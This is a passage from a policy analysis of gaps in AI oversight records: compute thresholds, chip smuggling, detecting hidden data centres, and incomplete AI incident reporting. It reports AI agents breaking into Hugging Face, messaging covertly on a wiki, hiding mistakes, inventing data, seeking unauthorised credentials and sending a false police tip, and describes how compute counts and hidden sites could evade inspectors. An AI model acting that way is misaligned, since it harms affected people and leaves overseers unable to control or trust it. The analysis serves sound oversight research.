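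The ban on unregistered sales gives owners a reason to register, because it turns part of a warning list into a permit list that they must be on to sell. It matters less to an owner who has no plans to sell, or who can register lawfully without naming anyone. Companies House's claim that people who own property through foreign companies "can no longer remain hidden" was plainly too strong in 2023. Hiding has become somewhat harder since 2025, when members of the public became able to apply for information about trusts. But Companies House gives no figures for how many evaders have given up or how much more they now have to spend. A lawyer's fee for setting up a trust would be a small expense for the owner of a London mansion.

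There is much better evidence that an incomplete list can pay for itself. Other agencies use the Treasury's Do Not Pay service to check payments before making them. Until December 2023, the service had only the public version of the death file, which leaves out deaths reported by the states. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports that after the Treasury got the full version, matches rose by 174% in 2024, while searches rose by less than 10%. Each search was therefore about two and a half times as likely to produce a match.

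The Treasury estimated that the full file had helped to prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments that year, at a cost of $4.6 million. Yet the file, which contained about 137 million deaths in January 2023, would be only about 88% complete given the 18.9 million missing records that the inspector general found. The House Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026) reports that a law signed in February 2026 made the Treasury's access permanent.

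The $113.5 million is the Treasury's own estimate and relies partly on information from other agencies. It measures payments caught, most of which may have been simple errors, so it doesn't show that determined fraudsters found fraud harder or gave up. The reply is therefore well supported for careless cases, which an incomplete list catches in large numbers at low cost. For determined evaders, it rests mainly on the plausible idea that trusts, front companies and stolen identities take money and effort.

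### How far AI developers resemble evaders

The companies that build the most capable AI models are few and well known, so a regulator would notice if one were missing from a register of large models, even without a second list to check against. For a whole company, then, q is close to one, and staying off the register would make little sense. British property is a much harder case because thousands of obscure foreign companies own it, and few people would notice if one failed to register.

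A regulator who knows every company still doesn't know how many models each one uses internally, how many training runs it has done or how many serious faults it has found. Selective omission among the leading developers is therefore more likely to involve single entries than whole companies. If a developer reports 30 minor incidents and leaves out the one that would bring a lawsuit, the registry has 97% of the developer's incidents, and a buyer who looks up the developer will see a company that appears to report everything.

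The incentive to omit an entry also varies between registries. A developer loses almost nothing by entering a model's name and a contact address, unless registration brings further duties, so it has little to gain by leaving the model out. Reporting an incident can do the developer far more harm, so deliberate omission is likely to be more common in incident registries, especially for the worst incidents.

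Large companies find it harder to keep secrets than a pensioner's relative does. Many employees may know about a serious fault, and any of them could tell a journalist or a regulator, which raises q. A well-known company also risks its reputation, not only a fine. The ownership tricks that OFAC describes are more likely among parties nobody is watching, such as a chip smuggler or a customer that rents computing power through a front company.

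There is little direct evidence about AI. New York's published hiring audits are equally consistent with selective omission and with fair tools. Telling the two apart would require a separate source on the employers who published nothing, like the Land Registry's list for British property.

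## Unreported computing power

No regulator can examine every new AI model, so some laws single out the models that took the most computing power to train. These laws rely on developers to count the operations used in training and report the total.

Computing power ("compute") has practical advantages as a trigger. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers also have to reserve chips well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, but they can't test its abilities until it has been at least partly trained.

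A capable model can be missing from the regulator's registry. Its training may have used too few operations to reach the reporting threshold, its developer may have miscounted the operations or split the training run, or somebody may have trained it on chips that the regulator doesn't know about.

### Counting and reporting operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two ways of counting. A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), their top speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

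C = N × L × H × U

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days at 40% of that speed would do about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

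EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is among the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, an older model's absence from the Commission's file means little. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not exempt it.

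The United States no longer has a federal reporting duty. The 2023 executive order had also told companies to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters, so revoking it removed the basis for lists of both hardware and models. California's 2025 law uses the same threshold as the order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents, but not to file a count of operations. Outsiders who find nothing about a model are in much the same position as the students who looked for New York's hiring audits.

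### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model excludes models below that figure, however capable they are. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should still cover many of them.

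backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't rescue a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which is meant to catch every model at the frontier.

The counting rules can also understate the computing power behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations the larger model used to generate private training examples, but not those used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be well below the threshold even if the larger model was well above it.

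The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission's scientific panel can alert it to such models. But somebody has to notice the abilities first, and the threshold was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better training methods as well as more chips, but a regulator would still depend on the developer to report it.

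### Miscounted and split runs

The Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error around their estimate. A developer could estimate 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in good faith, just below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.28 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest developer could reach the same estimate by understating U, the share of top speed its chips achieved, since outsiders can't observe it. Outside estimates are a weak check on both kinds of error. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

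On paper, splitting a training run into stages doesn't help a developer avoid the EU rule, because the guidelines treat all later development by the same company as part of one model and add the compute together. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so regulators may not be told about smaller improvements.

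An auditor could catch more of these omissions by starting from the chips instead of the models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the work its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that all run throughout a 720-hour month. The log should add up to 72 million GPU-hours, and if it adds up to only 65 million, the company must explain the missing 7 million. The auditor can detect the shortfall because they know the total independently of the log.

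Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That would be much better than trusting a single reported number, but for a company with a million H100s, 6% would still be 60,000 chips, enough to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 50 days. The method also works only for chips that the auditors know about.

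### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling is the best-studied way for chips to end up where American officials can't see them. Researchers at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

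Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) more recently estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. That figure is the median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. For exports, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For resale in China, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each seemed to handle and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents for exports and 700,000 for resale.

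The estimate of smuggled chips depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's median for this share is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The same evidence implies eight times as many smuggled chips at 10% as at 80%. The 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90% of the known total.

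CNAS, Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk have produced similar estimates, but the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the others probably did too.

Prosecutors have supplied some of the firmest evidence. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which the defendants allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork. In the largest case in Epoch AI's data, the Justice Department accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing servers on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. In a smaller case against Hao Global, a plea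 deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The Megaspeed case began with a comparison of two records, which showed that the Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (December 2026) reported an indictment alleging that an executive acting for Megaspeed had conspired to divert servers to China. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

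Smuggled chips matter to compute thresholds because a small fraction of them would be enough to pass one. In a single data centre, 33,000 H100s, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three months. Many of the chips are probably scattered, since journalists found many sellers dealing in dozens or hundreds. The Chinese government may also know where many of them are, because selling them is legal in China. An American list would omit these chips without showing that anything was missing. Under an international agreement, China could declare them, but inspectors would need a way to check that the declaration was complete.

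### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. They call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. Correctness means that known chips are doing what their owners declared, and completeness means that inspectors know about every chip that could train a model.

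Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked whether what countries declared was correct. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had declared its nuclear material, much of it at a research centre called Tuwaitha. Inspectors visited regularly, counted the material and found it where Iraq had said it would be. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited. The earlier reports on the declared material had been accurate, but governments had read them as evidence that Iraq had no weapons programme.

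The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to sign. Those that sign must declare much more, including their uranium mines, their factories for specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. They can then compare the declaration with these samples, trade records and satellite images. The IAEA can use this evidence to judge whether a country has any undeclared material or activities, as well as to confirm that declared material is in place.

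Proposals for AI agreements copy parts of this system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring to its environmental sampling. The second comparison is much looser, because enriched uranium in a sample is strong evidence of enrichment, whereas a building may use a lot of electricity for many reasons. Chips also emit no radiation that border guards could detect.

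### Checking known sites and looking for unknown ones

Most of the methods in these proposals check whether declared information is correct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which countries would gather their AI chips at declared sites. Inspectors there would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They would also use tamper-proof cameras and controls built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent, but this kind of equipment monitors places that inspectors already know about.

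Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused less on hidden sites than on monitored ones. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

**Chip records** are the most promising way to keep new chips from disappearing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But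 knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

**Satellite images** can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building |
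| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, based on a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. They think inspectors can't rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. In 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the EU's threshold, and one with 100,000 could exceed California's.

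Informants may be the best way to find hidden sites, because a large site needs builders, electricians and technicians, and any of them could talk. Small sites employ fewer people, so this method is also less effective for them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists whistleblowers, spies and interviews by international inspectors among the available methods. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They warn that sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with satellites and similar methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater sites are.

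### Searching the power grid

Koopmanschap and Barten think power records would be of little use for small sites, because a load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a mid-sized business. Parshall is more optimistic and looks at sites with as few as 16 H100s, the size at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would require registration. With cooling, such a site uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It also runs day and night, unlike most businesses. In one sample of 796 buildings with fairly high power use, only six had a load that steady, so inspectors could visit the few that stood out.

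Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each using about 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro checked the total on customers' meters against an independent measure, the power flowing into each part of the grid, and cut the theft by more than 80%. The same check would not reveal an AI developer that pays for its electricity, because the meter records all the power it uses.

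A careful evader would put the chips inside a larger business, where they would add no more than a fifth to its normal load. Parshall accepts that the grid data would not reveal such a site, and calculates how many random inspections would be needed instead. If M buildings could hide a site, K of them do, and inspectors visit n, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − n/M)<sup>K</sup>

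Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American buildings could each hide 16 chips. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over two years would need about 131 such sites, and inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one. America's workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch, so a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Allowing for small sites hidden inside much larger businesses raises the estimates to about 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller one.

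Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors can find a particular small site, while Parshall asks whether they can find any one of many, which explains much of the disagreement. Splitting a run across small sites makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall's figures are based on the assumptions that a visit to the right building always succeeds and that inspectors can trust the grid data. But a government hiding its own programme could falsify the data or generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that some aircraft carriers have reactors of that size.

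### Whether large runs will stay visible

Leading models have needed very large sites, which is a reason for optimism. Doing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months takes a site with about 33,000 H100s and over 30 megawatts of power, well above the minimum size that satellites reliably find.

Gains in efficiency weaken this case every year. Parshall uses an estimate that better methods currently cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At these combined rates, work that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need less than 10 megawatts in about a year and a half. The most advanced developers will probably spend the savings on still larger runs, so their sites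 should remain visible. Sites will be harder to find if they belong to followers who want to match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier.

An agreement that slowed research would also slow this decline. If methods improved by only 50% a year, as Parshall assumes they would under such an agreement, the number of operations needed would take nearly six years to fall tenfold.

But slower progress also makes longer training runs worthwhile. At today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Doing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time takes about 21,000 H100s, which satellites should be able to find. Parshall calculates that under the agreement, a run could sensibly last two years. The same number of operations would then need only about 4,000 H100s, or half that with the faster,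 less precise arithmetic that Parshall assumes. The site would use less than half the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

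## Unreported incidents and how to estimate them

Chips and data centres last for years, so inspectors who miss one can look again. An AI incident may be over in minutes, and the only traces may be in the logs of the company whose system caused it. Other people hear about it if a journalist reports it or if the company discloses it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### Where the entries come from

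The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news. People submit articles, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. In October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

The OECD runs a more automated monitor. The summary at the top of one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is labelled "AI generated". The monitor separates incidents, in which harm happened, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Another entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), covers research showing that models might deliberately deceive people. The monitor classes it as a hazard because the news stories reported no actual harm, so a count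 of incidents alone will leave it out.

News coverage is a poor sample of what goes wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. They will probably include a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian but miss a hiring tool that marks thousands of applicants slightly too low, unless somebody investigates it. This criticism comes partly from the founder of the AI Incident Database, Sean McGregor, who co-wrote both papers.

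Mandatory reporting can capture incidents that journalists never hear about, but it covers few systems. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, and their mileage every year. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, while reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. California also has a reporting law for the largest models, SB 53, and New York will have a similar one from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else.

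### California's definition of an incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it treats four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

- Somebody obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law means, roughly, a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
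- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A developer has 15 days from discovering such an incident to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that notifying the office is different from telling the public.

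Most of the events that made news in 2026 fall outside this definition. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody died or was hurt, so this was not a reportable loss of control. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this is less clear, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking. The developer makes the first judgement on whether a model deceived it and whether the deception showed a materially higher risk. If the state has no report, the developer may have decided that these conditions were not met, or may never have considered them. Outsiders face the same uncertainty under New York's hiring law.

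SB 53 also does not require a report of an incident, even a fatal one, if the model is below the compute threshold. Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it.

One argument for a narrow definition is that a state office with a few staff could easily be overwhelmed by reports of chatbots behaving oddly, much as the FDA's reviewers struggled with near-identical device reports. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the bill strong and that he had needed one the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed his earlier bill. Under the compromise, the state will usually learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone, and near misses that could have served as warnings need not be reported.

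### What the companies disclosed in 2026

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) exchanged messages on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial was narrower than this accusation, since it covered only pressure from the company's lawyers.

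The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Nolan gives the European deadlines as two days for the most severe incidents and 15 days for other serious ones. It isn't obvious that either deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* places the deadlines in the code of practice that OpenAI signed, and observes that they cover security breaches and serious harm, neither of which clearly describes a wiki full of agents. American officials had less information. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far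 in the United States would not cover these events.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes six more cases and sets rules for reporting future ones. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In these cases, models hid mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, or passed messages between training environments that should have been separate.

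Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve other organisations, will take longer. The public may therefore wait longest for the incidents that affected someone outside the company. Some of these delays are reasonable, since publishing a weakness before the other organisation has fixed it would help attackers, but OpenAI itself decides which cases are complex.

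The two accounts date the six cases differently. OpenAI describes them as behaviour it had "observed in the last six months", while Fried and Sabin put the earliest in October, 11 months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI did not notice the October case until the spring or later. A publication deadline that starts when an employee flags a case would not shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery.

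On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had presumably had the tip in their own files throughout, but with no indication that an AI had written it.

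| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible |
| Messages on DseWiki | About two months in 2026 | European Commission, date unknown; the public through Reuters, by early September |
| Six other cases at OpenAI | Earliest in October 2025, by Fried and Sabin's account | The public, 16 September 2026 |
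| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Police, after a two-month delay; Anthropic's public report followed on 9 October |
| "Over 80" losses of control alleged at OpenAI | During testing | California's Attorney General, before 16 November 2026 |

The last row comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

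NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed and higher than outside researchers had found, so some of the 80 incidents were probably unknown to the public. Others may be among those OpenAI had already announced, so 80 may overstate the number of undisclosed incidents. It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. No court has ruled on these allegations.

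OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously. His reply, as quoted in either report, does not dispute the number. If the complaint describes the admission accurately, the figure is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it to an official investigating the company.

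Other counts are much larger. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on 12 November. It refers to reports that several AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The suit is against five companies, and its claims are also untested. The gap between 80 and thousands may be due as much to what counts as one incident as to the number of companies. DseWiki could be one incident, or hundreds if each agent counts separately, or more than 15,000 if each edit does.

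### News reports against crash reports

Most kinds of AI have no official incident count to compare with the news. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, and Abraham and colleagues used them for the best direct test so far. They compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the number of collisions that companies had reported to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV had as many as 22.

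The two series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.123 gives 0.015, so the news total accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the official one. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

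They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", once with the news data and once with the DMV's. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck, as they would if two people sorted the months at random but used each label as often as before. Here luck would produce 9.7%. A measure called Cohen's kappa expresses how far the agreement goes beyond luck, as a share of the furthest it could go:

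κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure luck gives 0.

Much of this poor result comes from months in which the news database had no incidents. These made up 46 of the 85 months the paper covers, and they were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". None of them was free of collisions, because companies reported at least one to the DMV every month. The DMV data therefore never produced that phase, and the two sources could not agree in more than half of the months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or a third, compared with about eight matches expected by chance, so the news database does somewhat better when it contains any incidents.

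Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, whereas 85 months would have to start in February 2018. It also reports the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22 but states that every month had at least one collision. A correlation this weak would probably still be weak with 11 months more or fewer, but its second and third decimal places mean little.

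The mismatch also arises because the two sources count different crashes. Journalists pick out serious crashes, while the DMV counts even scraped bumpers, so a month with many small scrapes raises the DMV's count but not the news count. The news series also seems to include crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, which the DMV's file on autonomous test cars leaves out. The test is good evidence that news counts are a bad guide to the monthly number of collisions, but it is not evidence that the news misses serious ones. It doesn't give a coverage figure either, because Abraham and colleagues compared totals and did not match individual crashes.

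Abraham and colleagues think an expert can still learn a lot from the news entries by reading them instead of counting them. From the articles alone, they identified three real turning points: the first Waymo crash in California in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. However, they already knew the history, so this was an easy test of the method.

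The October 2023 accident also shows that companies can leave things out of mandatory reports. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's report to the federal road safety agency did not mention the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A crash count based on these reports would have been correct, but readers would have lacked the most important fact for judging how badly the robotaxi had performed.

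### Estimating the events on neither list

Researchers can use two lists of the same kind of event to estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose list A has 200 incidents and list B has 150, and 60 incidents are on both. Of the incidents on B, 60 in 150, or 40%, are also on A. If B is a fair sample of everything that happened, A must contain about 40% of everything that happened. A has 200 entries, and 200 is 40% of 500, so there were about 500 incidents. In general, with n₁ and n₂ entries on the lists and m on both,

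N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, which leaves 210 of the estimated 500 on neither. Even if the method's assumptions all hold, the estimate is uncertain because chance affects which incidents end up on both lists. A 95% range for the total would be roughly 420 to 580.

The lists have to cover the same kinds of event, in the same places and period, and whoever compares them has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. Missed matches make the estimate too large. If an analyst spots only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. An analyst could easily miss matches, because incident reports often leave out the name of the model or the company.

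The hardest condition to meet is that being on one list must not make an event more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the same news fail it badly. Imagine 1,000 incidents, of which newspapers cover 300. Database A picks up 200 of the 300, and database B, working separately, picks up 150. Since A has two-thirds of the incidents in the news, it will also have about two-thirds of B's entries, or 100. The estimate is then

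200 × 150 / 100 = 300

The method correctly estimates the number of incidents in the news but omits the 700 that no journalist covered. An analyst who reported 300 as the total would underestimate it by a factor of more than three, and the substantial overlap between the lists would make the figure look reliable.

The estimated total can also be too large if editors skip incidents that are already in an official file, because this reduces the overlap between the lists. A third list helps because an analyst can then check whether pairs of lists overlap more than expected, but three lists that draw on the same newspapers would still miss the same incidents.

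Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The obvious candidates are the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, but both are built on news reports, so the result would be close to the 300 in the example. Mengesha and colleagues use the two databases more cautiously, as a lower bound, since the true amount of harm can't be less than what is on record if the entries are accurate. To estimate harm above that bound, they combine other sources, such as surveys, or ask experts for a range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

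A company's internal list and a list compiled by outsiders would be a better pair, since logs and public websites are quite different places to look. If outside researchers found 20 incidents at a company, and 16 of them were among the 80 on the company's own list, the company would have caught about 80% of its incidents, and the total would be about 100. California could try this with OpenAI's 80 or more incidents and the Nightingale collective's findings, but to match them it would need a description of each incident, which the complaint says OpenAI has refused to supply.

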